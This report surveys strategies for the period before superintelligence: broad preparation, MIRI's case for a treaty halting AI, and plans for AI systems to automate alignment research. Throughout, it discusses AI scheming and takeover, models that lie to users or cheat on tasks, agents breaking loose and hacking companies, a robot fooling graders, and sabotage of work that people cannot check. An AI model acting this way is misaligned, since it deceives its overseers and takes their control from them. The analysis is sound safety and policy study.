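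Not everyone has a concave utility function. A government that mainly wants to dominate its rival, or a movement that wants to spread its way of life to as many planets as possible, might value the last slice as much as the first. It would then be indifferent between the two options, or might prefer to gamble.

Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the commitment credible would be very hard, and they hope AI can help, perhaps by running automated armies that are verifiably unable to violate a treaty. But that technology might not exist until someone has nearly won. So the example explains why rivals should want such an agreement now, but not how they could rely on it.

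The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules to prevent a small group from taking complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear which people could gain that control, they will have a reason to oppose the rules and more power to block them.

### When help arrives, and for whom

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can affect how soon superintelligence becomes useful for a particular problem, though advocates of deferral often treat the arrival of a helpful superintelligence as a fixed date. For example, researchers could collect the data that a model would need to work on defences against pandemics, or break a vague question into parts that it can answer. When AI labour is growing 25-fold a year, someone who is three months behind has less than half as much of it to use as someone who is not.

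Governments could fall behind in this way. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, civil servants in sensitive areas in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best models available to the public. Changing procurement rules, arranging secure access and training staff would take time. Earning politicians' trust would too, since they often choose human advisers for their loyalty and might treat an AI adviser the same way.

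Who will have access to a superintelligence is also undecided. It might advise only the leaders of one company, or nearly everyone. Wider access would make it easier to hold the powerful to account, though developers would still have to withhold some knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon.

The character of the advice matters as well. An AI adviser could flatter a politician or point out mistakes, and developers already make such choices when they write specifications for how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Its developers need to decide in advance what it should do if a presidential order seems unconstitutional, and how sure it has to be before it refuses. They can't leave this decision to superintelligence, because it affects what kind of superintelligence people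 get.

### Practice on systems slightly smarter than people

In the essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*, Steve Newman, a co-founder of the start-up that became Google Docs, makes a separate case for studying the period. Newman uses the phrase for the point when AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. Under this report's definitions, such AI would be an intermediate system.

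One of Newman's reasons is that people will have to manage systems smarter than themselves from the beginning of this period, so they need to learn how to do it well before ASI. This leaves less time for alignment work, which is a problem even for those who want to defer everything else.

Newman's other reason is that much of the critical safety work will probably happen during the period. Researchers can then use general-purpose AI to help with safety, and practise alignment techniques on systems where failure has real consequences. There may also be "wake-up calls", incidents serious enough to make governments act but still recoverable. This reason partly supports deferral, since it means leaving some work until better tools are available. It fits the early deadline only if the first such systems are weak enough for people to survive their mistakes.

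Newman expects the period to be messy and to last years, if not decades, which would leave time for this practice. Newman reasons that ability compounds in complex work. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who spends twice as long as necessary on each step, takes four times as long as necessary overall. A modest gain in ability can therefore turn a task from impossible to easy, but AI should take more than one generation to master everything, with the hardest tasks coming last. AI research also involves routine work and waiting for computers, so even a million Einsteins would eventually get in one another's way. Newman couldn't tell whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research.

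When Newman wrote the essay, computers could not write large programs. Genewein and colleagues now cite a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. AI has since climbed several rungs of Newman's ladder, so less time for practice remains than the essay suggests.

### The assumption that alignment works

Most of the preparations MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend are useful only if people stay in control. They list AI takeover among their challenges and acknowledge that alignment has no widely accepted solution, but they leave the subject mostly to other authors. To concentrate on the technology, Genewein and colleagues also assume that alignment will succeed well enough, though they warn that this is "by no means a given".

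This weakens the case for wider preparation more if takeover is more likely. Work on space law is useful only if people keep control. If the chance of takeover rises from 1% to 60%, the chance that people keep control falls from 99% to 40%, so the expected value of the work drops by a little more than half. That would justify moving many people to alignment, but not necessarily everyone. At a 90% chance of takeover, the work would keep only about a tenth of its value, and there would be a much stronger case for working on preventing takeover instead, including by stopping anyone from building ASI.

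Some preparation also makes takeover less likely. Rivals who have already agreed to share the benefits of superintelligence have less reason to neglect safety to build it first.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that people can't rely on deferral even if alignment succeeds. An aligned superintelligence would either have fixed values or do what its masters told it. If its values were fixed, people would have to choose them before building it, while all the difficult moral questions were still open. If it obeyed its masters, the answers would depend on who they were. The essay also argues that people probably can't solve the remaining problems one at a time, because a single failure could be catastrophic. It recommends a global moratorium on superintelligence to gain time to work on all of them.

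This choice is a little too stark. Developers might be able to give an ASI a fixed commitment to keep certain questions open, or put an obedient one under the control of many people rather than a few. But they would have to do either before the ASI existed. The essay's argument is therefore a strong objection to pure deferral, even for readers who think a moratorium is impractical.

### Bad forecasts and plans that fail

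Forecasts of superintelligence have a poor record. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, a small error in the estimated rate soon makes the forecast wrong by an enormous amount. Effective compute that grows tenfold a year increases 100,000-fold in five years, but at fivefold a year it increases only about 3,000-fold. They add that some forces speed research up while others slow it down, and that it is hard to measure early on which are stronger.

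Predicting what AI will invent is even harder. Someone in 1925 could not have drafted a treaty on nuclear weapons, because scientists did not discover fission until 1938. That person could have supported better ways to settle disputes between states, but even general preparation can fail. The League of Nations, founded in 1920, did not prevent the Second World War.

Some of the problems may also be too hard to solve in advance. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* compares them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in three hundred years, and predicts no meaningful progress in the next ten years. It recommends working to raise the chance that someone eventually solves them, instead of tackling them directly.

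Planning for only one danger can also make another worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that merging all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would give a few people control of the result. Legal rights for AI systems might make them less inclined to seize power, but could rule out some methods of aligning them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that preparation is like home insurance, which costs little if there is no fire and is unavailable once the owner can see smoke. The analogy holds for individual measures that take little money or effort. But officials have limited attention, and many such measures together can use up a lot of it. A bad treaty could also do harm even if superintelligence never came.

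### Preparation that holds up

The safest investments are those that would be worth making even if AI never reached superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a future they call Cognitive Industrialization, in which today's AI abilities become extremely cheap as computing costs keep falling. Even if the best models stopped improving, governments would face disruption to jobs, education and politics. They would need staff who can use AI and check its work, and a few experts in fields such as biosecurity and space law. These people would be useful in a fast transition or a slow one, and could change course if the forecasts were wrong.

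Conditional rules also cope fairly well with bad forecasts, because they take effect only when something happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing to treat the intelligence explosion as having begun once AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also propose limits on claims to space resources that would apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Such rules are hard to apply because AI companies hold much of the information needed to tell whether a threshold has been reached. In a very fast transition, the threshold might also pass before anyone reacted. Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend continual monitoring, a wide range of frequently revised scenarios, and practice at responding quickly.

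Specifications of how models should behave in a crisis are also useful early, since developers can test them on current systems and revise them after failures. They don't protect against a model that only pretends to follow them. An agreement to share future benefits doesn't require forecasting who will win or when, but it does require aligned AI and some means of enforcement.

The case for advance work is much weaker for detailed plans for a particular invention and for attempts to settle the moral status of digital minds by a deadline. The riskiest suggestion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is to speed up algorithmic progress now, so that less room remains for a sudden jump later. This might spread the change over more years and make it easier to manage. But it would also bring the first dangerous systems closer, and nobody could recover the lost time if alignment turned out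 to be harder than expected.

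## The view that the first superintelligence decides everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect that once anyone builds a superintelligence, people will lose control of AI and most other preparations will be useless. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Amadori and colleagues, who call this view the extinction doctrine, list Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk as above 95%. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade.

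Part of MIRI's case depends on a different definition of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the institute, defines it as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system might meet this definition long before it meets DeepMind's, which requires outperforming ten thousand coordinated experts at almost everything. The AI that decides humanity's future could therefore be an intermediate system that falls short of DeepMind's definition.

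### The first critical try

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides AI development into two stages. The first, Before, lasts until an AI or group of AIs is capable enough to kill everyone or to resist attempts to align it, when the second, After, begins. Developers can safely test their alignment methods only Before, and the methods then have to work After on the first try.

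This is a problem only if the systems in the two stages differ in ways that matter. One difference is opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a safe dictator of a country by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the job, so the test reveals little about what he would do with an army.

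Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they need to worry about. An AI that has only been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Researchers might instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do, but they would need a theory linking those states to its later behaviour. Testing that theory on an AI that could really seize power would mean taking the risk they were trying to avoid. The AI might also change a great deal as it became more capable, or design successors that worked differently.

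The next premise is that nobody could recover from the first serious failure. Amadori and colleagues argue that an ASI with almost any goal would want energy and computing power, and would eventually take resources that people need to live. By then it could outmanoeuvre any attempt to switch it off or change its goals. Nobody would survive to learn from the failure the way aircraft designers learn from crashes.

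If both premises are true, experience with intermediate systems is a weak guide to what comes after them. The supplement compares alignment research to physics before Einstein. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions in many fields, but anyone who used it to send cargo to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to having several superintelligences police one another, since that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

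Success Before does not prove safety After, but it doesn't follow that alignment will fail. Engineers have landed space probes in conditions they could not fully reproduce on Earth, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people sometimes get such things right the first time. They think this takes a strong predictive theory, which AI research lacks. Scher and colleagues add that nobody writes an AI's goals by hand. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers whose workings researchers mostly can't interpret, and the resulting models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The case for near-certain doom depends at least as much on these claims as on the impossibility of testing.

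### The reply from small steps

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes AI takeover seriously but rejects Yudkowsky's confidence. The essay argues that developers never need to make one enormous leap in capability. They could start with AI agents that reliably follow instructions on machine-learning projects that would take a human expert a year, then have those agents build a trustworthy system for two-year projects, which would build the next system in turn. Each generation would only have to align a successor slightly more capable than itself.

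A weaker system can supervise a stronger one in several ways. Many one-year agents could jointly check the work of a single two-year agent. They could also train it on past forecasting questions whose answers they know but it does not. As the work became harder to evaluate, more AI labour would be available to evaluate it.

The essay also argues that training carries over to new situations better than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. They compare misaligned AI to people who use contraception, an option that did not exist when evolution shaped human desires. The essay replies that most people still want children, so evolution's training carried over fairly well. The example gives some support to both sides, since people still want children but use contraception to have far fewer than they could.

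Small risks can still add up over a chain of small steps. If each of twenty generations has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, and no later generation can repair a failure, the whole chain has about an 82% chance of success. At 95% per generation, that falls to about 36%. According to the essay, errors should shrink instead, because an AI that follows instructions fairly well can help build one that follows them better. One commenter doubts this, citing an experiment where a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball because the human graders could not tell the difference. An AI could similarly learn to produce alignment research that looks sound to human reviewers but isn't.

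The more fundamental objection is that a small increase in ability can create a large new opportunity. Suppose a company gives an employee slightly more access to its accounts every month, until one month the employee can, for the first time, empty them and escape. The employee has hardly changed, and the company can't tell from a year of honest work whether the employee is honest or was waiting for this chance. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point about AI. A system with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more capable rivals later, and its failure would warn people. But a system that could succeed with 95% confidence would still be in a significantly new situation.

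The essay's answer is that an AI near the start of the chain would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it trained on, with no army and no permission to act as it likes. This answer is good if the AI obeys out of something like habit, but it fails if the AI obeys only because disobedience would not yet benefit it. The two sides disagree mainly about which kind of obedience current training is likely to produce.

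A longer intermediate period would give developers more chances to find out. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one critic estimated that three years of work with near-human AGI would make a takeover about three times less likely, which would still leave a 30% risk if the risk was 90% to begin with.

### What would count as evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. A reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, suggests that an AI is unlikely to attempt a takeover unless it knows it could succeed. If so, both sides expect weak systems to behave well, and observing that they do does little to settle the argument.

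Developers could run a more informative test by publishing, in advance, predictions of how their next model will act when it gains a kind of option it never had in training. If such predictions held for several generations, including cases where a model could gain from misconduct and believed nobody was watching, the small-steps view would become much more credible. If models behaved differently once an opportunity was real, or if methods that worked on one generation kept failing on the next, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

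In an anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. These incidents support their claim that present training does not make AI reliably obedient. The incidents also show that misaligned systems can reveal their misalignment long before they can take over, which is the kind of warning the small-steps view relies on.

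MIRI's treaty proposal, by Scher and colleagues, lists possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field that has successfully solved problems for years and an established consensus that its methods would work on an ASI. These conditions are hard to reconcile with the comparison to Newton, whose theory had a far longer record of success and the agreement of nearly every physicist. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator would spot an anomaly like the one in Mercury's orbit, and they conclude that the world should back away from the problem entirely.

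### Staying out of the intermediate period

People who accept this argument think the best strategy is to avoid the intermediate period entirely. Nobody knows how capable AI must be for Before to turn into After, so each more capable generation risks crossing the line. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

The 2025 treaty proposal also explains why governments shouldn't wait and stop later. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police how people use it as well as control the training of new models. AI chips also keep spreading, which makes them harder to track. The team judged at the time that simply running existing models would not obviously speed up work on ASI substantially. The Navier–Stokes proof has made that much harder to believe, so a treaty signed now would probably need stricter limits on the use of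 existing models than the draft contains.

Someone can support a halt without sharing Yudkowsky's estimate. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries already take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. But at 10%, the case for a halt depends more on practical questions, such as whether it would hold and whether it would make the eventual ASI safer.

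### The proposed agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries, and either of the two could veto its main decisions. The agreement would limit the number of calculations (floating-point operations) that developers can use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site and may use only listed methods |
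| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits would have stopped ordinary commercial work even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. By the middle of that year, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that maximum. People could keep using those models, but not train them much further.

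Countries would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group that small could therefore be used for a little training in secret, but a banned run would be impractical.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a limit on computing power would soon fail without it. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years,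 a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. A single invention can also save years, as the transformer did by cutting the necessary computation about sevenfold.

A country that built ASI in secret would endanger everyone, so the draft allows members to act against any state, including one that never joined. They would normally start with sanctions, but could move on to sabotage, seizing chips or, as a last resort, bombing data centres. The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

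The United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Each could still spy on the other and threaten force, so the agreement would ultimately depend on deterrence between the two countries most able to break it.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible six-stage route to the agreement. The two governments would first make a joint declaration on responsible AI and start tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The world would use the halt to work on alignment and other problems, and would build superintelligence only in the final stage. This gradual approach follows the precedent of arms control, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that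 the next generation of AI might already be too dangerous.

The team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its technological lead, while industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers and data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned ASI. They aim this reply mainly at readers who are more hopeful about alignment than MIRI is. The agreement could also fail if a new method removed the need for large numbers of chips, or if a country kept a secret project going. Leaders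 who suspected such a project might have to choose between trusting the agreement and racing to build ASI themselves.

### When a ban could end

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban. The signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the project.

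By September 2026, there were bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Andrea Miotti, one of Amadori's co-authors, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that month, Aguirre welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

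People who want to stop the race to superintelligence disagree about when it could resume. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of only six months, which never happened. MIRI's proposed conditions for resuming are mostly technical, though governments could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. The moratorium proposed in the essay on solving post-alignment problems would last until people had also settled difficult moral questions. The Statement on Superintelligence would give the public a veto, so a ban could continue even after scientists agreed they knew how to build ASI safely.

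## The view that intermediate systems should help make their successors safe

Many researchers who take AI takeover seriously want to give intermediate AI systems a growing share of the alignment work, with each generation helping to align the next. They think human researchers are too few and too slow to align a superintelligence by themselves, and they doubt that a ban would last long enough for humans to finish the work.

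*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a typical version of the plan, which it criticises. Developers start with AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests but are too weak to take over. They check that these agents aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Many copies of the agents then work with human researchers on a slightly more capable successor, until the team can estimate how likely the successor is to scheme. If the risk looks low enough, the successor joins the team and helps to assess the next system.

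Under this plan, people hand over the work gradually. At first they choose the questions and interpret the results, while the agents run experiments. Later the agents propose new lines of research and assemble safety assessments, and people act more like a funding body reviewing its grants. People give up the main responsibility only when agents outperform them at every relevant task. Like the small-steps reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, the plan assumes that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last.

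### From iterated amplification to automated researchers

This strategy needs some time between the first useful systems and the first uncontrollable ones. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that there would be such a period, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI should arrive before AI that is excellent at it. In his "slow takeoff", the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one. That is still very fast, since a doubling now takes about twenty years.

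In the same year Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a way to get through such a period, called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. Together they are slower than one assistant but more capable (amplification). Developers then train a new assistant to give the same answers directly (distillation), and the process repeats with copies of the new one. If every question splits into ten, the assistant after three rounds imitates a person with three levels of helpers, the lowest of which has a thousand.

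The method works only if hard questions can be split into easier ones and errors don't build up from round to round. The first experiments used simple algorithmic problems, so they provide little evidence about how well it would work for research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, however finely the task was divided.

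OpenAI's "superalignment" team, founded in 2023, planned to build a roughly human-level alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. Carlsmith calls such a system an "alignment MVP", after the start-up term "minimum viable product". It only has to match the best human experts in alignment, and people may still supervise it.

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" for this work, when AI can radically improve safety but has no real chance of disempowering humanity. Good security widens the sweet spot, since a system that could escape from a careless company might not escape from a careful one. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that if people can slow AI development only for a limited time, they should save much of that time for the sweet spot, when each month yields far more research.

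There may be no stage at which AI is a great alignment researcher but can't yet take over, because the same abilities might be enough for both. If there is such a stage, it might last only weeks. Developers who continue to superintelligence must eventually move past it and depend on the AI's motives, so they still face Yudkowsky and Soares's first critical try, though the strategy can give them much better methods for it.

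### What the laboratories plan to do

OpenAI still has a version of this plan. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says its most urgent goal is an automated AI researcher that would work on alignment while people remain part of the process. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached the stage of a "research intern" in September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have the full researcher by March 2028.

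By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI has therefore delegated a large volume of work to agents while its staff still make most of the judgements, as the plan requires at this stage.

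A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment science blog recommends about half a dozen separate safety checks, called "bumpers" after the rails on a bowling lane. If one check catches a problem, developers go back and try again. The post concedes that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper from Meta, proposes a variant in which people never hand over the research. Developers would train AI specifically to collaborate with human researchers, so that the two improve together. This keeps people informed, but a rival that removed them from its research might move faster.

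### The race between safety and capability

AI labour that speeds up alignment research can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe, or hold off on building them until they can. The second loop has to keep up with the first or restrain it.

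Alignment research could fall far behind capability research if AI can do even somewhat less of it. Suppose AI does its share instantly, and people still have to do 10% of capability research but 40% of alignment research. Capability research could then be up to ten times as fast as today, and alignment research only two and a half times as fast. An alignment problem that would take five years today would take two, and in those two years capability researchers would do twenty years' worth of work at today's pace.

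Alignment research could well lag in this way because it is harder to judge. Capability researchers can often measure progress with a number, such as a model's prediction error or its score on a test. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than others. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which has no single score but produces results that others can repeat. Some of it is closer to philosophy. A researcher who argues that a method will still work on a system nobody has built can't check the answer, and Carlsmith notes that people have a poor record of settling such questions.

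One reader adds in the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* that capability research can ultimately be judged by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. A company can also repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after wrongly declaring a dangerous system safe.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to hope that AI systems can help with alignment research. Experiments on AI run at the speed of computers, unlike experiments in biology, and alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. Agents that cheat or flatter their users are also bad at capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix those faults. That incentive helps only if the fixes arrive early enough and also work for alignment research, where mistakes do more harm.

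Developers could favor safety research by reserving computing power for it. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. According to OpenAI's figures from August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power going to experiments on its Astra models by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed. OpenAI concludes that computing power under new controls will naturally flow to other research. A reservation would need to be firm, because none of that computing power has to go to safety unless someone assigns it there.

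### A trial on ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of the strategy at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, invented training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

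The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents never knew about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

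Another experiment came closer to the plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is probably inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the best dataset using the same kind of audit that produced the score.

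So a weaker model can already do useful alignment work on a stronger one when people can specify the fault and measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder faults may appear only over days of work, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes. They think alignment might then improve more slowly than capability. Agents also have no measure of success to work toward when a fault is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it.

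### Using untrusted systems to judge alignment

Critics say the plan is circular, because developers need aligned AI to work out how to align AI. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who in 2024 called this an "ordering error". As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders held a stronger view. They thought that even unaided humans should not attempt the problem, and that people should first find ways to make human researchers more intelligent.

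Carlsmith replies that the first automated researcher doesn't have to be a superintelligence. Aligning a system at the level of the best human experts can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, and is probably much easier. If people could align a superintelligence alone, they could also align an expert-level system and then have its help with the rest.

People can also use work from a source they don't trust, provided they can check it. This is easiest with proofs and repeatable experiments, and harder when the check depends on the author's honesty. An employer's code review may catch mistakes but miss a flaw that a programmer has deliberately hidden, so the employer also needs some evidence of the programmer's honesty.

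Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to develop better ways to check the rest of the research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can recover them with its help. Or they could train an AI on easy problems and test it on moderately hard ones, to help predict how it would behave on problems too hard for people to judge.

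A scheming AI could behave well on every problem people can check and sabotage the others. Carlsmith thinks the first systems able to do safety research may not be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they are, developers might detect it, or restrict them to work that people can verify thoroughly. Carlsmith finds using schemers even in this way frightening and would first look for another plan. Circularity therefore doesn't defeat the approach in its early stages, when people can check the work. In later stages, people have to infer how an AI will behave on work they can't check.

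### Convincing work that is wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be those people don't notice. Some will be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents will also produce far more research than people have time to read.

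A safety assessment can be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Suppose researchers start out thinking the next system is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and they run ten studies, each twice as likely to give a reassuring result when the system is safe as when it is scheming. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results multiply the odds of safety by 1,024 (2¹⁰), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one study, which would leave the chance of scheming at about 33%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption.

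The usual proposal is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. One method is iterated amplification, and another is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Bowkis and colleagues think these methods could help, but that none of them yet combines overlapping evidence correctly. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely, and planting errors in research to see which checks catch them.

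Anthropic's bumpers are another partial answer, as long as the checks fail for different reasons. The post acknowledges that repeatedly using the same tests will favour models that happen to pass them. Success could also make people careless. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to near-human-level AI might seem to go well at first but leave little margin for error when something fails.

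### The temptation to skip the step

A company with an automated researcher has to choose how much of the researcher's time to spend on safety, and competition pushes the company towards capability. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doubts that greatly accelerating such research is right for the field as a whole. OpenAI concedes that it "cannot assume" progress in safety will keep pace.

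Some critics fear that the strategy gives companies an excuse to race ahead. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but thinks people should judge the strategy on its merits and deal with the misuse separately. He has consistently argued that automated alignment research makes restraint more useful, not unnecessary. The later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discloses that he now works at Anthropic.

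Pachocki proposes letting confidence in safety limit how fast companies scale up their systems, with auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing common standards. Pachocki also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Without outside enforcement, the company that wants to release a system also decides whether the safety work on it is finished.

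### Better forecasts and negotiations first

Carlsmith suggests using early AI not only for alignment research but also to secure computer systems, forecast risks, find agreements that rivals would accept and verify compliance. Some of this work is easier to check than alignment research. For example, developers can compare an AI's forecasts with what happens and train it on the results. Better forecasts might help a government recognize sooner that it needs to slow AI development, and better verification might help it trust a rival to do the same.

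The value of such tools depends on when they arrive. In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut argue that people pay too little attention to the order in which AI changes the world. They describe three possible paths:

- AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, which arrives in a world much like today's.
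- AI transforms the economy first. People learn to manage human-level agents by trial and error, but many lose their jobs and governments may struggle to keep up.
- AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so they have better tools when more dangerous systems appear.

Each path requires different preparation. On the first, automating safety research is especially urgent, and many other problems can wait for superintelligence. On the second, plans that need strong political support become more realistic. On the third, people could prepare for large-scale cooperation that would be impossible today. Vaintrob warns in a shorter post that preparations that assume today's world with AGI added could be almost worthless if earlier AI has already changed that world.

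People can also influence the order by investing in some applications before others and helping users adopt them. Pachocki says, for example, that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to automated AI research and alignment. This example also shows why it is difficult to put other applications first, since leading companies have strong reasons to automate AI research early and tools for public reasoning have no comparable sponsor. Forethought expects technology to advance without large jumps, which would leave time for other applications. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the article, adds that new tools can spread quickly through services people already use, as spam filters did through email.

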